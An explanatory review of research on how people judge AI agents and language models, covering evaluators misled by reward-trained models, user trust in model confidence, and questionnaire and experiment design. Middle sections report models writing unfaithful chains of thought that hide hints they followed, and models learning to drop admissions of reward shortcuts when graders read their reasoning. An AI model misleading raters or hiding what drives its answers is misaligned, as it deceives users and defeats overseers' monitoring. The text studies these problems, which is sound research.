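Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take roughly 15 minutes to read. People had only three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument, and they might have caught many more errors with more time. The models were also small even for 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. In programming, the reward came from two easy tests rather than from people, and a model trained this way could be expected to write programs that pass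 easy tests and little else.

But more careful raters might not have solved the problem. The reward model in the first column learned from people who had no time limit, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted still rose by 24 points. When Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

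The evaluators judged a learner's output, as teachers do, but their judgments weren't used to train it. The experiment shows how convincing the finished models were to people in a hurry, but not what would have happened if the same people had kept rating the models and gradually learned to recognise their habits.

### What users believe about an answer

Most people who judge a language model's answers aren't training the model and only want to know whether to believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 such users questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each of 40 answers was to be correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all in public use at the time.

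A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might produce, so researchers can calculate its confidence in an answer. Users normally don't see this figure. Steyvers and colleagues compared it with users' own estimates to find out how much of the model's confidence its explanations conveyed.

It conveyed very little. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the model's own confidence is higher for the correct one about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. The users' estimates were higher for the correct one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, users also overestimated how often the models were right. In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), Steyvers calls the result a "disconnect" between what the models know and what people think they know.

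The researchers' choice of questions may partly explain the overestimate. They deliberately included many on which the model's confidence was low, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. Someone who had found chatbots more reliable in daily use would have guessed too high without being unusually gullible. The users' difficulty in telling correct answers from wrong ones is better evidence, because that measure doesn't depend on how often the model is right.

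In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write each explanation in a long version, a short version and a bare version with only the answer and a statement of confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the bare versions had about 9. Users had more confidence in longer explanations, but these didn't help them recognise correct answers. On a measure of that ability, where guessing scores 50%, users scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare versions, a difference small enough to be chance.

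The stated confidence also had a strong effect. Users believed answers that began with "I am sure" more than those that began with "I am somewhat sure", and believed "I am not sure" least. The researchers had told the model which phrase to use, so the wording did not reflect its actual confidence. One explanation expressed doubt about a correct physics answer.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings in which doubtful wording happened to go with low confidence, or sure wording with high confidence. In these ratings, users estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. But nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the phrases more, or stop noticing them.

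Matched wording also did not improve users' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. A person who learns that the model is probably wrong about a point of law may still not know the right answer. Across the multiple-choice experiments, users chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. The same information would be more useful to a rater, who can mark an answer down without knowing the right one.

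Even a model that reported its confidence perfectly would often mislead people, because its confidence is an imperfect guide to whether its answers are correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out that a model's confidence can accurately reflect how often it is wrong without showing which answers are wrong. In the paper's example, a model with a 25% error rate would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to get the rate down to 5% by withholding the answers it is least confident in.

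These users weren't teachers, and their estimates never changed a model, but their reactions suggest what raters might reward. If a rater prefers an answer because it is long or begins with "I am sure", the reward model will learn to score those features highly, and the language model will produce them more often, whether or not the confidence is justified. Measuring this would require an experiment in which people's ratings train a model.

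### Reasoning that people can read

Many newer models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call these steps faithful if they describe what determined the answer. Nothing guarantees that they do, because the model generates the steps as text, just as it generates the answer. A reader may still assume that the steps show how the model reached its answer, which would make them more revealing than any display in the earlier experiments.

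In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

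In some tests, the researchers trained models on questions with wrong hints and rewarded them for following the hints. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, with a hint that the answer is fish. The model gives a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint. A reader would think the model had weighed the medical evidence badly and might try to correct its knowledge of diet, when the problem was that it had followed the hint.

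The unfaithful reasoning was also substantially longer on average than the faithful reasoning. Steyvers and colleagues found that users put more confidence in longer explanations, so readers might find unfaithful reasoning more convincing. That is only a guess, because Chen and colleagues analysed what the models wrote, not how people reacted to it.

The percentages don't measure how often models' written reasoning is unfaithful in general. The hints made the situation artificial, and Anthropic adds that the questions may have been too easy for the models to need their written reasoning. On a harder problem, a model might have to write down the steps it depends on. The figures also come from two models released in early 2025, and newer ones follow wrong hints less often.

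*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions, without planted hints. One sign of it is a model that contradicts itself across two related questions. For instance, it might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, with a sensible-looking argument each time. A person who saw only one of the two replies would have no reason to doubt it. The paper finds that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

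*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this research and reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also describes work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how much a reader can learn from the reasoning about what influenced the answer. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out something important. The agent on the grid could truthfully say that it moved up because there was a vase to its right, but leave out that it would have moved up anyway.

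Visible reasoning could help people rate answers even if it is unfaithful, for example by containing an arithmetic slip that a rater could spot, while faithful reasoning could be too long or technical to help. Researchers could test whether reasoning helps by giving raters equal numbers of right and wrong answers and showing the reasoning to only half of the raters. If approval of right and wrong answers rose equally, the reasoning would only have made the model seem more competent. The experiment should measure both trust in the model and accuracy on individual answers, because the bar charts that Ghai and colleagues showed to people labelling census data changed trust in the right direction but misled some of them on individual labels.

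### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

Developers increasingly use other language models to grade a model's work during reinforcement learning, because people can't read all of it. A grader that can read the chain of thought may give a higher score to reasoning that looks careful or honest. The model then has the same incentive as the robot hand, because it can earn reward by making its reasoning look better.

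OpenAI writes in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that models may learn to write misleading reasoning if their reward depends on their chain of thought (CoT). The company therefore aims to reward models for their actions and answers, and not directly for their reasoning.

Suppose a model finds a shortcut that gets it a good score without doing the task properly, and writes this down in its reasoning. If a grader penalises the admission, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Leaving out the admission may be easier to learn, and it would leave a person who reads the reasoning worse off, because the model would still be using the shortcut but its reasoning would no longer show it.

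OpenAI didn't always manage to follow its own policy. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders saw the models' reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood, an outside AI safety research organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

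Hiding the reasoning from graders removes the most direct pressure to make it persuasive, but some pressure may remain. The same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes its answers more persuasive could also make its reasoning more persuasive.

Human raters could create the same pressure as automated graders. A rater who marks an answer down because of a suspicious step in the reasoning is teaching the model about the step as well as the answer. In most of the earlier experiments, a display was useful because the teacher could act on what it showed. But if raters reward or penalize a language model for the reasoning they see, its reasoning may be less reliable the next time. Developers can still have people read the reasoning to find problems, and then change the tasks or how they score answers, without rewarding or punishing the reasoning itself.

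## How perceived intelligence, transparency and trust are measured

Researchers measure how intelligent an agent seems by what people write on a questionnaire or do in a test. They can't compare these responses with a known correct answer, as researchers can when they study whether people approve misleading answers from language models. The wording of a questionnaire matters a lot. For example, if a competence scale includes the word "responsive", an agent scores higher for being obedient.

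### Questions about intelligence

The simplest measure is a single question. In the comparison of advice with critique, teachers scored each agent's intelligence from 0 to 10. This takes seconds, which helps when someone has to rate several agents in a session. But each person has to decide what intelligence means, and researchers can't tell whether a score was carefully considered. Scales also vary between studies. Tusseyeva and colleagues describe one that runs from 1 ("very intelligent") to 5 ("not at all intelligent") and another that runs in the opposite direction.

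Asking several related questions averages out some of the carelessness. For the Godspeed questionnaire, Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, chose five pairs of opposites for intelligence. People place the robot between 1 and 5 on each:

- incompetent – competent
- ignorant – knowledgeable
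- irresponsible – responsible
- unintelligent – intelligent
- foolish – sensible

The pairs come from a scale that the psychologists Warner and Sugarman had used to study how people judge one another from appearance, speech and handwriting. Some pairs suit a person better than a program. For example, a teacher may not know whether an agent that breaks a vase is irresponsible or just untrained.

To check that such items belong together, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people's answers to the different items rise and fall together. For k items that vary equally and have an average correlation of r with one another, it is

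$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Bartneck and colleagues cite three studies in which the intelligence items had alphas between 0.75 and 0.77, above the customary minimum of 0.7. With five items, an alpha of 0.75 corresponds to an average correlation between items of only 0.375, so someone who finds an agent knowledgeable is moderately more likely to find it responsible.

A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure intelligence. *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.91 for perceived intelligence, but 0.97 for all its Godspeed and satisfaction questions combined. Participants may have relied on one general impression to rate how alive, kind and clever the robot was and how much they enjoyed using it. But alpha also rises with the number of items, and with 30 items, an average correlation of about 0.5 between them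 gives an alpha of about 0.97.

The evidence on whether Godspeed separates intelligence from other qualities is mixed. Tusseyeva and colleagues include perceived intelligence among the scales that one analysis found too closely correlated, but Ho (2018) gives that analysis's correlations, from 0.67 to 0.89, only for anthropomorphism, animacy and likeability. *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (2020) reports that in another analysis, of answers from 215 people, the intelligence and likeability items mostly formed separate groups. However, *Measuring the Perceived Social Intelligence of Robots* reports that Godspeed scores have more to do with whether a robot seems friendly and helpful than with whether it seems to understand people.

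The HRI Scale Database, in *Godspeed scale* (2024), gives the questionnaire 23% on a checklist of good practice because the original paper included no factor analysis and no test of validity. However, the checklist shows 4 of 13 items ticked, which is 31%. According to *How Can I Assist You Today?* (2024), Bartneck himself reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found the scales consistent except for perceived safety.

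The main alternative is the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), which measures competence with the items "capable", "responsive", "interactive", "reliable", "competent" and "knowledgeable". It scores 85% on the same checklist in the HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024). *Validation of the Robot Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pan, Croft and Niemeyer, 2017) used the scale in a task where people handed objects to a robot, and the items for each attribute again grouped together.

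RoSAS is the better-tested scale, but it is a risky choice for studies of teaching because two of its six competence items, "responsive" and "interactive", are close in meaning to "compliant". If a lit arrow raised each of those scores by 3 points and left the other four unchanged, the agent's competence score would rise by 1 point. Godspeed has nearly the same two words under animacy, meaning how alive the robot seems. An obedient agent could therefore seem more competent on RoSAS but only livelier on Godspeed. Tusseyeva and colleagues treat competence and perceived intelligence as practically the same thing, which hides this difference.

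### Questions about transparency

A single question about transparency has an extra problem, because people may not agree on what the word means. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, argue that questions such as "Is the robot transparent?" give inconsistent data. They wrote 64 statements, tested them on 322 people and kept 26, which form three groups:

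| Part of the scale | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Illegibility | "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me." |
| Explainability | "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions." |
| Predictability | "I feel confident in predicting the robot's next moves." |

Each part of the questionnaire had an alpha of about 0.93. The researchers then showed 901 other people a video of the robot Pepper behaving either transparently or obscurely. The average scores for the two behaviors differed by about 2 points on a seven-point scale, so the questionnaire can detect a large difference.

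The measure is less good at separating one kind of transparency from another. In the first test, the 322 people saw pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. The researchers separately varied how well it explained itself, how legible its behaviour was and how predictable it was. Setting aside the other influences, better explanations accounted for about 12% of the variation in the predictability score, while actual changes in predictability accounted for only 7%. A robot that explains itself well may make people feel they can predict it even when they can't.

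None of the 26 statements covers whether the robot used what the person told it, which is what a transparency score of 10 meant in the critique experiment. A researcher who wants to measure use of a teacher's advice would have to add questions about it and test them.

### Trust and reliance

Most studies of trust in AI also use questionnaires. The most popular, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has 12 statements, seven expressing trust (such as "I am confident in the system") and five expressing distrust. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues replaced "system" with "AI" and tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. In one video the AI worked properly, and in the other it failed.

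Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust and combined the answers into one score. Scharowski and colleagues found that separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the data better. The alphas were 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust, and the correlation between the two scores was −0.70, strong but well short of −1. The two-score version still exceeded one of the limits for misfit that they had set in advance (0.103, against a maximum of 0.06). It distinguished good systems from bad ones, but the bad chatbot claimed that the sky was brown, and a teacher would find it harder to compare two half-trained agents.

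All these questions measure trust as an attitude. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the agent alone on the grid, and Scharowski and colleagues stress that measuring one does not measure the other. Someone may trust an agent but keep watching it because she enjoys the game, or distrust it but leave because she is bored.

Having participants bet money can make their reliance on a robot easier to interpret. *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a study of explanations from robots that play a game, combined questionnaires with bets. Participants watched each game and bet on the robot they expected to win.

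A similar test would work for the agent on the grid. Suppose a teacher earns $1 whenever the agent reaches the exit, and can pay 30 cents to supervise an attempt and guarantee that it succeeds. Supervising leaves her with 70 cents, so she should leave the agent alone only if its chance of success is above 70%. Unsupervised, an agent that succeeds nine times in ten would earn her 90 cents on average, and one that succeeds three times in ten would earn her 30 cents. A trust score of 5 out of 7 doesn't show whether she would supervise an agent, but her decisions about these two show whether her trust is calibrated.

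### First impressions and later ones

The timing of the ratings also matters. Tusseyeva and colleagues tallied how perceived intelligence changed in the studies they reviewed. Some studies appear in the tally more than once because different groups or conditions gave different results.

| Comparison | Significant rise | No significant change | Significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after meeting the robot | 5 | 11 | 2 |
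| From one session to another | 3 | 9 | 1 |

In their conclusion, they write that ratings seem to fall once people have met the robot, but increases outnumber decreases. Their abstract is closer to the count, with ratings tending to rise for commercial or more recent robots and fall for older or custom-made ones. Neither statement includes the most common result, which was no significant change, though many of the studies were small and could have missed real changes.

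Ratings taken before people meet an agent measure their expectations. In one study, people who knew only that a robot bartender would serve them expected it to be more intelligent than they later judged it to be, although nobody tested whether the difference was significant. Later ratings depend on details of the agent's behaviour. In an experiment with virtual agents, perceived competence rose between an introduction and a presentation if the agent gestured as it spoke, and fell if it didn't.

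Changes in a teacher's ratings are harder to interpret when the agent is learning, because both the teacher and the agent can change. If a teacher's rating rises from 5 to 7 over three lessons, the agent may have improved, or the teacher may have got used to it. Researchers can separate the two by saving a copy of the agent after the first lesson and having the teacher rate that copy again after the third. If she now gives the copy a 6, about half of the rise came from a change in the teacher.

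Tusseyeva and colleagues expect people's ratings to change less when they start with more information. Someone who has seen a video of the task, for example, has less to discover. A display could therefore affect how much ratings change over time as well as how high they are.

### Testing what people understand

Researchers can also check whether people understand an agent by asking them to explain how it works or to predict its next move. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, asked 124 students who had not studied AI to do both. The students watched an agent play a simple war game, in which it controlled a tank and chose which object to attack. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damaging friends.

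A quarter of the participants, roughly, saw no explanation. Others saw heat maps of the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's estimates, or bars that showed what kinds of reward it expected, or both. To produce the bars, the program keeps a separate estimate for each kind of reward, c, and adds them together to choose an action:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

An attack with a total value of 70, for example, might combine 100 for damage to an enemy fort with −30 for damage to a friendly city. Someone who saw only the 70 wouldn't know that the agent had taken the city into account.

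At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's target before they saw its choice and the explanation. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions against four basic facts about it, with 100 points for all four. People who had seen both explanations scored about 23 points higher than those who had seen none, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005).

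However, the combined explanation was tiring. The bars made the task more mentally demanding than the heat maps alone did (p = 0.007), and people who saw both felt more pressed for time than the separate effects of the two explanations would account for (p = 0.015). At three of the decision points, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with no explanation made the best. At one of these points, a participant with both explanations considered health, friends and enemies and predicted the wrong target, while a participant with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy.

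The comments make it plausible that too much information misled people, but the ranking alone is weak evidence. If the explanations had no effect on predictions, each of the four groups would come last at three or four of the 14 points by chance. The bars seemed to help in other situations, especially when the agent unexpectedly ignored enemy tanks. Anderson and colleagues warn that an overall average would hide such differences.

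Descriptions and predictions test different kinds of knowledge. A person can know that an agent maximises its score but be unable to work out which target is worth most. Another can predict the agent's usual choice without knowing the reason for it. The students who misread the PR2's gaze showed that ratings of understanding cannot replace either test.

A teacher who has just told an obedient agent to go right can predict its next move without knowing anything about what it has learned. Prediction tests should therefore use squares where she has given no advice. If there are four possible moves, her score should also be compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

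### Other reasons for a high score

Teachers usually rate transparency, intelligence and performance on the same form, within a minute or so, which makes a halo effect more likely. Bartneck and colleagues recommend mixing items from different scales and adding irrelevant ones, such as "optimistic – pessimistic", to hide the purpose of the questionnaire. But someone in a good mood can still rate every item generously. Asking half of the teachers only about transparency and the other half only about intelligence would at least stop one rating from influencing the other.

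A teacher may also give an agent a high transparency score because she takes "transparent" to mean "obedient". This can easily happen when she is asked whether the agent's use of her feedback was clear. To distinguish the two, the researcher can ask separately whether the agent did what it was told and whether the teacher knows why it moved as it did when she gave no feedback.

Good performance can raise every score without a halo effect. Even the transparency score may rise, because a direct route to the exit is easier to follow than a wandering one. Adjusting statistically for reward helps only if reward captures everything the teacher noticed about the performance. For example, an agent might earn a good total reward but make one ridiculous mistake in front of the teacher, and the adjustment would not account for that mistake.

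Novelty and order can favour the first or last agent in a session. Varying the order between teachers keeps this from favouring one agent on average, but it doesn't remove contrast effects like the one in the game of "hot and cold". An agent may be rated differently in a session with three others than it would be alone.

### How many teachers an experiment needs

Bartneck and colleagues warn that a small group may be unable to detect a small difference between two robots, and advise a power analysis. Power is the chance that an experiment will find a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. When each of n teachers rates two agents, the smallest average difference that an experiment can detect with 80% power is roughly

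$$d = \frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where d is in standard deviations of the teachers' differences. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 24 teachers, the number in several of the teaching experiments, the formula gives 0.57, and a more exact calculation gives about 0.6. If the difference between a teacher's two scores typically varies by 2.5 points from person to person, the agents would have to differ by 1.5 points out of 10.

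A researcher would need about 90 teachers to detect an effect half that size. Comparisons between separate groups need even more people, because differences between strict and generous raters no longer cancel out. With two groups of 12, like the groups that labelled census data, the effect would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations to be detected.

Small experiments also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With 24 pairs of scores, a result is significant only if the observed difference is at least 0.42 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations, about seven in ten such experiments would miss it, and the rest would all overestimate it by at least 40%.

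Testing many ratings creates the opposite risk, of finding effects that don't exist. If an experiment makes five independent tests at the 5% level and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^5 = 0.23$$

Teachers' ratings usually rise and fall together, so the five tests are not independent and the true risk of at least one false positive is probably lower. A threshold of 0.01 for each test keeps that risk at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent. The researcher can also name one main outcome in advance and treat the rest as exploratory, which reduces statistical power less than the stricter threshold.

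### Why a correlation does not show mediation

If teachers who rate an agent as more transparent also rate it as more intelligent, that correlation alone does not establish mediation. Mediation would mean that a display changes rated transparency, which then changes perceived intelligence. Perceived intelligence could also affect rated transparency, or success or a pleasant session could raise both ratings.

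Random assignment of the display doesn't solve this. It makes the groups comparable in everything except the display, but nobody has assigned teachers at random to find the agent transparent. Consider an invented case in which T is rated transparency, I is perceived intelligence, and X is 1 for teachers with the display and 0 for the others:

$$T = X + h + e_1, \qquad I = h + e_2$$

Here h is how much the teacher enjoyed the session, and e₁ and e₂ are unrelated noise. The display raises rated transparency by one point, but neither the display nor transparency affects perceived intelligence.

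If h and e₁ vary equally, then among teachers with the same display, those who rate transparency 1 point higher will rate intelligence half a point higher on average, because they enjoyed the session more. A standard mediation analysis multiplies the display's 1-point effect on transparency by this half point, so the estimate is that the display raises perceived intelligence by half a point through transparency. Since the display has no overall effect on perceived intelligence, the analysis must also show it lowering perceived intelligence by half a point in some other way. Both findings are false, and a larger sample would only make them look more certain.

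To test mediation properly, researchers would have to change understanding separately from the display. They could show all the teachers the same coloured map and give a random half of them a short lesson in how to read it. If those teachers predicted the agent's moves better and also rated it differently, understanding would be a more likely cause. But the lesson might have affected the ratings in another way, such as making the teachers feel more involved.

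### Calibration error

Whether a rating is accurate is a separate matter from what caused it. The calibration error, E, is perceived competence, P, minus actual competence, A, on the same scale:

$$E = P - A$$

The error is positive when the teacher overestimates the agent and negative when she underestimates it. A Godspeed score can't serve as P, because 4 out of 5 for intelligence doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. Bartneck and colleagues say the scores are for comparing robots and have no absolute meaning. The researcher should instead ask the teacher how many of the next 100 attempts the agent would complete without help, and then run those attempts.

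The invented figures below show what could happen if a display made a weak learner and a strong one both seem better.

| | Actual success | Estimate without display | Error | Estimate with display | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak learner | 40% | 50% | +10 | 70% | +30 |
| Strong learner | 90% | 60% | −30 | 80% | −10 |

In an experiment with only the weak learner, the display would raise the teacher's estimate by 20 points and triple the error. With only the strong learner, the same display would seem to improve the teacher's judgement. Across both learners, the average size of the error is 20 points with or without the display, and the teacher still estimates the gap between the learners at 10 points when it is actually 50.

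Researchers should also report the size of the errors, not just their average. If half the teachers overestimate an agent by 30 points and the other half underestimate it by 30, the average error is zero even though every teacher is badly wrong.

This measure covers only competence at the task. A researcher who thinks of intelligence as the ability to learn could ask participants to predict how well the agent would do on a new map after ten attempts, then compare their predictions with its actual performance.

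### A better experiment

An experiment could separate these influences by combining three display conditions with two learners. Some teachers would see an informative display, such as a map of the learner's current estimates. Others would see an uninformative display that looks the same but shows a recording from someone else's lesson. The rest would see no display. Each teacher would train a strong learner and a weak one in random order, without knowing which was which.

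Both learners would obey every instruction immediately and for exactly one step, so compliance could not explain any difference. They would differ in how well they learned from the results of their moves. The researcher would limit each lesson to, say, 40 instructions, so no teacher could steer the agent through every attempt.

After each lesson, the teacher would predict the agent's moves on squares where she had given no advice, then estimate its success rate and decide whether to pay for supervision. She would then rate its intelligence and transparency in a questionnaire. To measure the quality of her teaching, the researcher would give every teacher's recorded advice to the same type of learner and test that learner on its own. This would show whether the display had led to better instructions, regardless of which learner she had taught.

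The results would distinguish several of the explanations for why transparency might affect perceived intelligence:

| If the main effect is that | Intelligence ratings | Predictions and reliance |
|---|---|---|
| The display informs teachers | The informative display widens the gap between the strong and weak learners | Improve with the informative display |
| Any display impresses them | Both displays raise the ratings of both learners | Do not improve |
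| Seeing how the program works disappoints them | The informative display lowers the ratings of both learners | Improve with the informative display |
| They care only about obedience and results | Displays make no difference once results are equal | May improve anyway |

The main outcome would be the gap between each teacher's estimates for the strong and weak learners, compared across displays. To detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two displays with 80% power, the researcher would need about 100 teachers per display, or 300 in all. That is more than ten times as many as in most experiments on teaching, but people could take part online, as the people who trained the cartoon dogs did.

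A useful display could also improve the teaching, and therefore the agent, so the teacher might rate the agent higher for its results. To control for this, the researcher could show observers recordings of the lessons with the same moves and instructions but a different display or none. Since only the display would differ, any difference in the observers' ratings would have to come from it. If the teachers' ratings differed more than the observers' did, the extra difference might come from better teaching or from the experience of being in charge.
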